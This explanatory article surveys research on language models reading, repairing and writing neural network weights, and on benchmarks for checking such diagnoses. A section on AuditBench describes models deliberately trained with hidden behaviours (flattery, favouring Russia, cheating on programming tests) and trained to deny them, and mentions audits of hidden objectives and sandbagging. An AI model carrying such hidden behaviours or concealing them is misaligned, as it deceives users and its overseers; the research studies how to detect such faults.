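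This approach works best when the editor already knows a good solution. Kundu also had Claude write networks from scratch for Acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum that must swing upwards. The two networks it completed took much longer to swing the pendulum up than a briefly trained network did. When Claude could run its network 25 times and revise it, the result was slightly better than the briefly trained network, so feedback can make up for some missing knowledge.

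### One tractor, two repairs

In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Timo Oksanen (2026), an engineer at the Technical University of Munich, gave the same faulty network to two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The network had 253 weights and had learned to drive a tractor with quick steering. On a tractor whose wheels respond more slowly, it strayed more than two metres from the path on 352 of 512 simulated routes. Each model could make 25 proposals, with a simulation after each one, but couldn't run code itself.

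| | Weights that aren't zero | Failed routes |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 252 | 352 of 512 |
| Astra's repair | 220 | 0 of 512 |
| Fable's repair | 25 | 1 of 512 |

Astra multiplied groups of weights by chosen factors and kept most of what the network had learned. Fable set 227 weights to zero and used the remaining weights for its own controller, which had the same structure as one it designed from a blank network. Astra's repair is therefore mostly a correction and Fable's is a replacement, although their failure counts are nearly identical. Oksanen ran only one such session with each model, so the difference may not be a stable trait. He cites an experiment by Lehmann (2026) on game-playing networks in which Astra instead rebuilt the network and Claude Opus 5.5 made small edits.

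Identifying the cause of a fault is not always enough to repair it. In one test, ten separate runs of Fable each had to propose an edit straight away, without any simulation. All ten identified the same cause: the wheels lag behind the steering command, so the network keeps steering too far and the tractor swings from side to side. Only two of the ten edits stopped the failures, and three made the steering worse.

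The cause itself seems to be right. Oksanen calculated each edited controller's damping, or how quickly a swing dies away. Edits that damped the swing more led to fewer failures (rank correlation −0.98). Fable identified what to change, but usually couldn't work out by reasoning alone how much to change it.

Oksanen also ran a simple search that changes all the weights at random and keeps any improvement. With 25 simulations, its five runs ended with between 1 and 28 failed routes, so a program that did no diagnosis could repair most of the fault. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that raises a score may come from search rather than understanding. From a blank network, though, the random search failed on every route even with 1,000 simulations, while both language models produced controllers that failed on none. Their controllers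 also steered the real tractor without anyone intervening.

### A robot that misread its instructions

The best evidence for a repair that changes a specific, identified part comes from a simulated robot arm. π0.5, a network with 3.6 billion weights made by the company Physical Intelligence, converts camera images and a written instruction into movements. Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026) found in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* that π0.5 often did the wrong task when an instruction used unfamiliar words. When told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source", it picked up a plate, although it could turn on the stove when given the usual wording.

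Astra could read the weights, run Python and request up to 50 batches of simulator trials or other tests. In its best session, it changed 65 rows of the embedding, each of which belongs to one token. Each row moved towards the row of a familiar word:

E′ = (1 − α) · E + α · E_target

With α = 1, the row for a word like "cooker" becomes the row for "stove". With α = 0.5, it moves halfway there. For ambiguous words, Astra used the average of several targets.

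On 765 new paraphrased instructions, the edit raised the success rate from 86.3% to 92.0%, fixing 48 failures and causing 4 new ones. All of these changes were among the 335 instructions that contained an edited token, where success rose from 74.3% to 87.5%. Outcomes for the other 430 did not change, because the network never uses the edited rows for those instructions. Two other sessions also raised the robot's success rate, to 89.4% and 88.0%.

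Zhang and colleagues ran two controls on the best edit. Moving the same 65 rows by the same distances in random directions gave 85.2%, so the direction mattered. Replacing each row completely with its target gave 90.5%, which doesn't differ reliably from Astra's 92.0%. Most of the benefit therefore came from Astra's list of which words to connect, and little or none from its choice of α.

They also replayed fixed camera images to see how one of the other edits changed the robot's movements. Before the edit, the planned movement for "activate the cooktop" was 2.41 units away from the one for the usual stove instruction. Changing only the lengths of the edited rows left the distance at 2.42, while changing only their directions reduced it to 0.41. The edit changed the movement as the diagnosis predicted, which supports the mechanism.

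Even so, the fault may not have begun in the embedding rows. The original language model probably knew what a cooker was, and later training on a narrow set of instructions may have damaged the link between the word and the task. Astra's edit is specific and well tested, but it works around that link more than it restores it, like a small dictionary placed in front of the network. In one later part of the network, the edit even moved the activations further from those for the usual instruction, although the resulting movement came closer to the usual one.

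### A model and its damaged copy

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, planted a fault at a known location in a copy of Qwen3.5-27B. They overwrote eight rows of one MLP's output matrix with noise about 200 times as large as the usual weights, after which the copy solved almost no problems. They then gave the copy's weights to another instance of the same model and told it that some values were corrupted, but not which ones. It could run code on the weights and use up to 20 batches of forward passes, but had no access to gradients or the original weights.

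The model found the corrupted matrix and wrote new values into it. The damaged copy's accuracy on maths problems rose from 0% to 33%. On six sets of image questions that the model hadn't seen during the repair, the copy recovered 83% of its original accuracy. The recovery in maths seems less complete, because the undamaged model solved about 57% of a larger set of similar problems.

This is a clear case of correcting a located fault, but "self-repair" needs some qualification because the editor was the undamaged model, and the broken copy didn't have to diagnose anything. The noise was also 200 times too large, so a short script that looks for oversized rows could probably find it. Smaller models in the same family still failed. The 2B model made no edit, and the 4B and 9B models' edits left the copy at 0%.

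Fan and colleagues also asked the 27B model to improve its own undamaged weights. Eight sessions ended with a check on reserved problems. In the best of these, the model's accuracy in maths rose from 57.2% to 63.8%, and in five it withdrew its edit. When accuracy improved, fewer answers ran out of tokens, so the fault resembles the looping in the smaller Qwen model. The model also had a ready-made function that weakens a matrix's output along a chosen direction, which made one kind of edit much easier to think of.

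Fan and colleagues did not allow edits to the final norm or the output layer, or edits that only rescale a whole matrix. Hu and colleagues set the same limits in their tests on the smaller Qwen. They also asked for edits that Astra could justify with evidence about the parts responsible for the fault. These rules exclude some simple ways of masking a loop, but they still allow an edit to a middle layer that overrides the fault.

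### Edits that break something else

A repair can fix the target and harm the rest of the network. *IWIBench* (von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues, 2026) measures both effects. Eight language models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort, edited the weights of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, in 30 tasks of ten kinds. One task was to make "saffron" mean "cube", so that Gemma would answer that a saffron has six faces. Others were to update a fact, make French the default language or stop Gemma from agreeing with false suggestions. The editing models could read and write weights and run Gemma a limited number of times, but had no code or gradients.

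The score for each task is:

reward = max(0, (e − b) / (1 − b)) · r

Here b and e are the shares of target tests that the model passes before and after the edit. The *retention* r is the share of control questions that it still answers correctly, out of those it got right before. If an edit raises the target score from 20% to 60% and keeps 90% of the controls, the reward is 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.45.

The table gives the totals for four editors. Before any edit, Gemma passed 104 of the 551 target tests and 2,288 controls.

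| Editor | Target tests passed | Controls lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium effort | 284 | 66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 251 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 225 | 162 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 115 | 228 |

DeepSeek's edits gained 11 correct answers and lost 228. GPT-6.1 Sol at medium effort had the highest average reward, 0.46, just ahead of Astra's 0.44, even though it lost over three times as many controls as Astra. The reward formula penalises lost controls lightly, since an edit that fully achieves its target but breaks one control in ten still scores 0.9. Someone repairing a model that people already use would probably want a much heavier penalty.

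Raising GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort from medium to high improved its reward on 4 of the 30 tasks and lowered it on 6. Each editor attempted each task only once, so chance could account for differences this small.

### Faults that have resisted repair

No editor in *IWIBench* got Gemma to put extracted information into a required data format by default. Only one improved Gemma's control over the length of its answers, from two successes in nine to three. Giving one word a new meaning and swapping the labels in a classification task were much easier. GPT-6.1 Sol passed all 112 tests of swapped labels at every effort setting. The format and length edits may have failed because they depend on many choices over a whole answer, while a new label can work through a few tokens.

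Zhang and colleagues had little success with faults other than wording. In 13 further sessions, they asked Astra to help robots cope with changed cameras and backgrounds, moved objects, new tasks, failed grasps and distracting text. Astra withdrew 12 of its edits, and the one it kept raised success from 48.0% to 48.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two of the withdrawn edits later seemed to help slightly on new trials, so Astra's withdrawals aren't a perfect guide to what works.

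The sessions on failed grasps show how a plausible diagnosis can be wrong. In 141 of 178 failed trials, the robot opened and closed its gripper at least six times, which looked like a loop that caused the failure. But Astra found that failed trials had more switches because they lasted longer, and that the gripper didn't switch more often per step than in successful trials. An edit made the gripper reopen more often after an empty grasp, as intended, but successes fell from 213 to 208 out of 352.

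Another robot network, FastWAM, had a fault with a known cause. The benchmark's instructions sometimes include technical text about the camera and starting position, and removing it raised success from 48.6% to 70.0% on 210 matched trials. Astra tried to get the same benefit by editing the weights to detect this text and suppress its influence, which amounts to masking it. Success rose from 47.7% to 51.3% on a larger set of trials, but the edit failed a check on paraphrased instructions and Astra withdrew it. Three follow-up sessions didn't find a reliable repair either. Astra's tests suggest that the technical text also changes how the network represents the words around it, so suppressing the text doesn't undo that change.

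Takehi and colleagues suggested that an edit can remove an obstacle to an ability but can't add an ability that the network lacks. This fits the robot that already knew how to turn on a stove, and the ordinary maths mistakes of Gemma 3 270M, which no edit reduced. It doesn't fit FastWAM so well, because FastWAM could do the tasks once the extra text was gone, yet no edit reliably removed that obstacle. It also doesn't fit the MountainCar network, which had never learned to swing back and forth until Claude added that ability by writing in a rule that Claude already knew.

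## How can a diagnosis be checked against a known answer?

The most direct way to check a diagnosis is to compare it with the correct one. Nobody knows the correct diagnosis for an ordinary trained network, so researchers build test cases whose explanation they know in advance. They have written artificial functions, turned programs into network weights, and trained models to misbehave in chosen ways.

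### Artificial neurons

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) presents more than 2,000 small functions that imitate parts of a network. The examiner can try any input and see the output, but can't see the code. It must describe each function in words and, for some functions, also write code that reproduces it.

About half of the functions work on numbers, and most of the others change text, for example by reversing a word. The rest include synthetic neurons. To make one, the team instructs a language model, Vicuna-13B, to answer 1 if a word has to do with a chosen concept and 0 if it doesn't. The neuron's activation is the probability of a 1:

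s = p(1) / (p(0) + p(1))

A synthetic neuron for the concept "road transport" returns 0.98 for "car", 0.41 for "bicycle" and 0.0004 for "boat". Some synthetic neurons respond to two unrelated concepts, like the polysemantic neurons in real networks. Other functions contain a fault. One returns a country's capital, except for countries in Asia, where it returns "undefined", so an examiner that only tries France and Peru will miss the fault.

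For functions on numbers, a program compares the examiner's code g with the true function f:

E = average of (f(x) − g(x))² / average of f(x)²

The code passes if E is below 0.1. For functions on text, the code has to give the right output on ten test inputs. A description in words is scored by whether a second language model can use it to pick the matching example out of three. The table shows how often GPT-4 succeeded.

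| Functions | What was scored | Own experiments | Given examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | code | 33% | – | – |
| Text | code | 23% | – | – |
| Text | description | 82% | – | – |
| Synthetic neurons | description | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Factual relations | description | 78% | 74% | 92% |

Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The two rows for text show how much the result depends on the scoring, because a vague description can be enough to pick the right example out of three but not to reproduce the function.

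GPT-4 often failed on synthetic neurons because it tended to start with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a neuron that responds to spiders or to *The New York Times*. Its success rate rose from 56% to 89% when it started with ten words, two of which fitted the concept. It also missed small regions in which a function behaved differently.

One published example shows that even a numerical score can fail to reveal a wrong answer. The function drops from 9.7 to 0.7 at around x = 5.7. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50, and the results showed the drop, with values of 8.05 at 5 and 3.81 at 6. It then reported that the drop lay between −6 and 0. On test points spread evenly from −128 to 128, the error E of its code is only about 0.04, because the code is right almost everywhere else. A fault that affects few inputs could go undetected in the same way.

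Newer models would probably do better on FIND than GPT-4 did in 2023. But the examiner sees only inputs and outputs, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that it can identify a mechanism inside a network.

### Programs turned into weights

Testing claims about mechanisms requires a network whose internal computation is known. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, produces such networks by translating programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language designed to describe what transformers compute. Researchers can give the weights to an examiner and compare its explanation with the original program.

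By 2026, language models could do a similar translation without a compiler. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the rules and code of a simplified version of Breakout, a game in which a paddle keeps a ball in play to break bricks. Astra wrote a network for it in one reply, without training or testing it. The network scored 517, while a network of the same design that the team had trained for 500 million steps scored 25. Goworek and colleagues point out that the trained network was probably a weak comparison, because another group's better-tuned training reached 679 on Breakout, though perhaps under different conditions. On two other games, Seaquest and Asterix, the networks trained for 500 million steps scored higher than Astra's.

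Astra's Breakout network uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights and 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the network back into Python. Both models had the weights and the game's rules and code. They could write programs to analyse the weights, but they were told not to run the network. Each finished within about six minutes.

Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the team tested. The two examiners also agreed on how the network works, and their account matched the design Astra had described when it wrote the weights. The network does not use the bricks to choose its moves. In the first layer, two units detect the ball's direction and the other four compute where it will come down. The second layer then steers the paddle to that spot.

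The two examiners did as well with much weaker networks made by other models, including one that scored 1 point, and their programs reproduced those networks' bad moves. Both also translated Astra's network correctly when they were told nothing about the game. So these two models can recover a complete mechanism, including its faults, from the weights of a network of this kind.

### Why trained networks are harder to read

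Trained networks look very different from Astra's. Astra set about 4% of the weights in the Breakout network, and those weights have a median size of 10 and a maximum of 1,000. In a network trained on the same game, nearly all the weights are in use, with a median size of 0.08 and a maximum below 9.

Large weights make a unit act like a switch. If the boat network computed 1,000·x1 − 500, its output would be 500 with a boat and −500 without one, and a single if-statement would describe it. With typical weights of 0.08, a unit's value may depend on dozens of small contributions, none of which decides the result alone, and then there is no such rule to read from the weights.

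Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, found the same pattern on 20 unpublished games. When language models could design their own networks, 93% of the numbers they wrote were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Lehmann calls these networks "programs in network form". When he reset the best language model's networks to ordinary starting weights and trained them, they solved only 1% of the test episodes, so training did not find comparable solutions within his budget.

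Written weights can also be fragile. In a second set of networks, whose design Lehmann had fixed, random noise as large as the first step of ordinary reinforcement learning removed most of the networks' success. Training tends to produce networks that work without such exact values, so an examiner's success with written weights is poor evidence that it could explain a trained network.

It would help if language models could write networks for tasks that usually require training. Goworek and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits, for which no short set of rules works well. Astra had to write the weights in one reply, without seeing any of the images. Its three networks classified 50% of the test images correctly on average. A simple program that compares each image with the average image of each digit got 82%, and a trained network of the same design got 97%.

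The comparison isn't quite fair to Astra, because the other two methods had 60,000 training images to learn from. But Astra's errors show where a written program stops working. Astra designed detectors for strokes, loops and bars, then matched them against several hand-drawn versions of each digit. This method recognised 74% to 86% of the 0s and 1s but only 17% to 23% of the 9s. Written networks can therefore serve as test cases for tasks that a program could do anyway, but not yet for most tasks that people train networks to do.

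### Models trained to misbehave

A third approach takes an ordinary trained model and trains it further to add a fault. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. One version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests, and another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests.

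They planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit the behaviour when asked. One used only examples of replies that reveal nothing, and the other, called KTO, also penalised confessions. This produced 14 · 2 · 2 = 56 models.

In AuditBench, the known answer is the behaviour that researchers trained into the model. They do not know which weights produce that behaviour, so the benchmark can test whether an examiner detects a fault, but not whether it locates or explains one.

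An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows some of the results.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and simulated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
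| Chat and forced openings, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In the second method, it writes the user's side of a conversation, and in the third, it continues a reply whose first words the examiner has chosen. None of the three requires access to the model's internals. A helper model generates up to 100 different prompts, runs them all and returns the results. Without the helper model, none of the three methods improved on ordinary chat.

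Honesty steering uses the model's internals by pushing its activations in a direction that separates honest replies from dishonest ones. The other internal tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, a second kind of steering, and a method that reads the model's provisional predictions from a middle layer.

Whether the internal tools helped depended on how the team had trained the model. For models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessions, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For the corresponding models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. For models trained with KTO, internal tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

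Sheshadri and colleagues cite two other audits. In one, three of four human teams found a hidden objective. In the other, teams without access to internals couldn't identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Access to internals may therefore matter more for some faults than AuditBench's averages suggest.

### Good tools that didn't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also judged the tools separately from the agent, by checking whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't make the agent more successful.

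One reason was that the agent neglected some tools. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted the agent. Under honesty steering, models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

The agent also failed to draw conclusions from good evidence. In the model that cheats on programming problems, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of such problems. The agent then asked general questions about coding and puzzles but didn't check whether the model's solutions only worked on the given tests.

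The choice of tool sometimes made a large difference. Some of the models express scepticism about regulating AI, but only when a conversation turns to specific laws. In one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. The agent also found it in 15 runs with forced openings and a helper, so access to the model's internals wasn't necessary.

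### Are planted faults easier to find?

Success with planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be unusually easy to audit because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces. A side effect of the poisoning also exposed the language model that Astra always identified from its weights.

AuditBench contains models with the same 14 behaviours, planted by different training methods. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the models trained on documents with the milder training against confessions, but in only 22.2% on those trained on conversations with KTO. The way a fault was planted can therefore more than double the success rate, so a result from one planting method can't be assumed to hold for another. The comparison doesn't measure how hard natural faults are to find.

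Planted faults can also be harder to detect than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained to hide their behaviour, while Qwen3.5-0.8B's looping is obvious to anyone who reads its answers. The objection is probably strongest for tools that search a model's internals for traces of fine-tuning. A direct comparison would need natural faults with confirmed causes. Researchers could confirm a cause by, for example, retraining the model without the suspected examples.

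The scoring has a related weakness, because Llama had quirks of its own before the team planted any. An agent that reported one of those would have found a real problem, but its guess would have counted as wrong.

### Controls for a diagnostic study

Even with a known answer, a test can be unfair if the examiner has no way to find it. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) address this in *WeightBench*, a set of 42 tasks on reading, repairing, writing and compressing networks. They wrote a reference solution for every task and required it to clearly beat a simple baseline, which it did in 39 tasks. Only 21 of the reference solutions used no more access than the examiner had, so on the other tasks an examiner might fail because the answer can't be found from the weights alone.

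WeightBench also includes edits that the team considers impossible because the network never learned the necessary knowledge. The examiner has to distinguish these from edits that are only difficult. Three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500, about the same as guessing. Engineers using a tool that can't recognise an impossible repair may spend a long time attempting it.

These studies, and the experiments on raw weights, suggest the following controls:

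- Researchers should fix the grading rules before the first run, as Kundu did, and score the details that an engineer would act on, such as a fault's trigger.
- They should include sound networks and count false alarms. All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour, and wrong guesses cost the agent nothing.
- They should scramble the weights, which ought to make the examiner fail. They should also reorder the hidden units along with all their connections, which ought to leave its answer unchanged.
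- They should compare the examiner with a short script, and with the same examiner limited to inputs and outputs.
- They should plant each fault in several ways and test many different networks instead of repeating runs on one.
- They should enforce limits on access. Goworek and colleagues only told their examiners not to run the Breakout network, though a later check found no violations. WeightBench blocks and logs unauthorised forward passes.
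- They should change the part that the diagnosis blames and make random changes of the same size elsewhere. If both stop the errors equally well, the test doesn't support the diagnosis.
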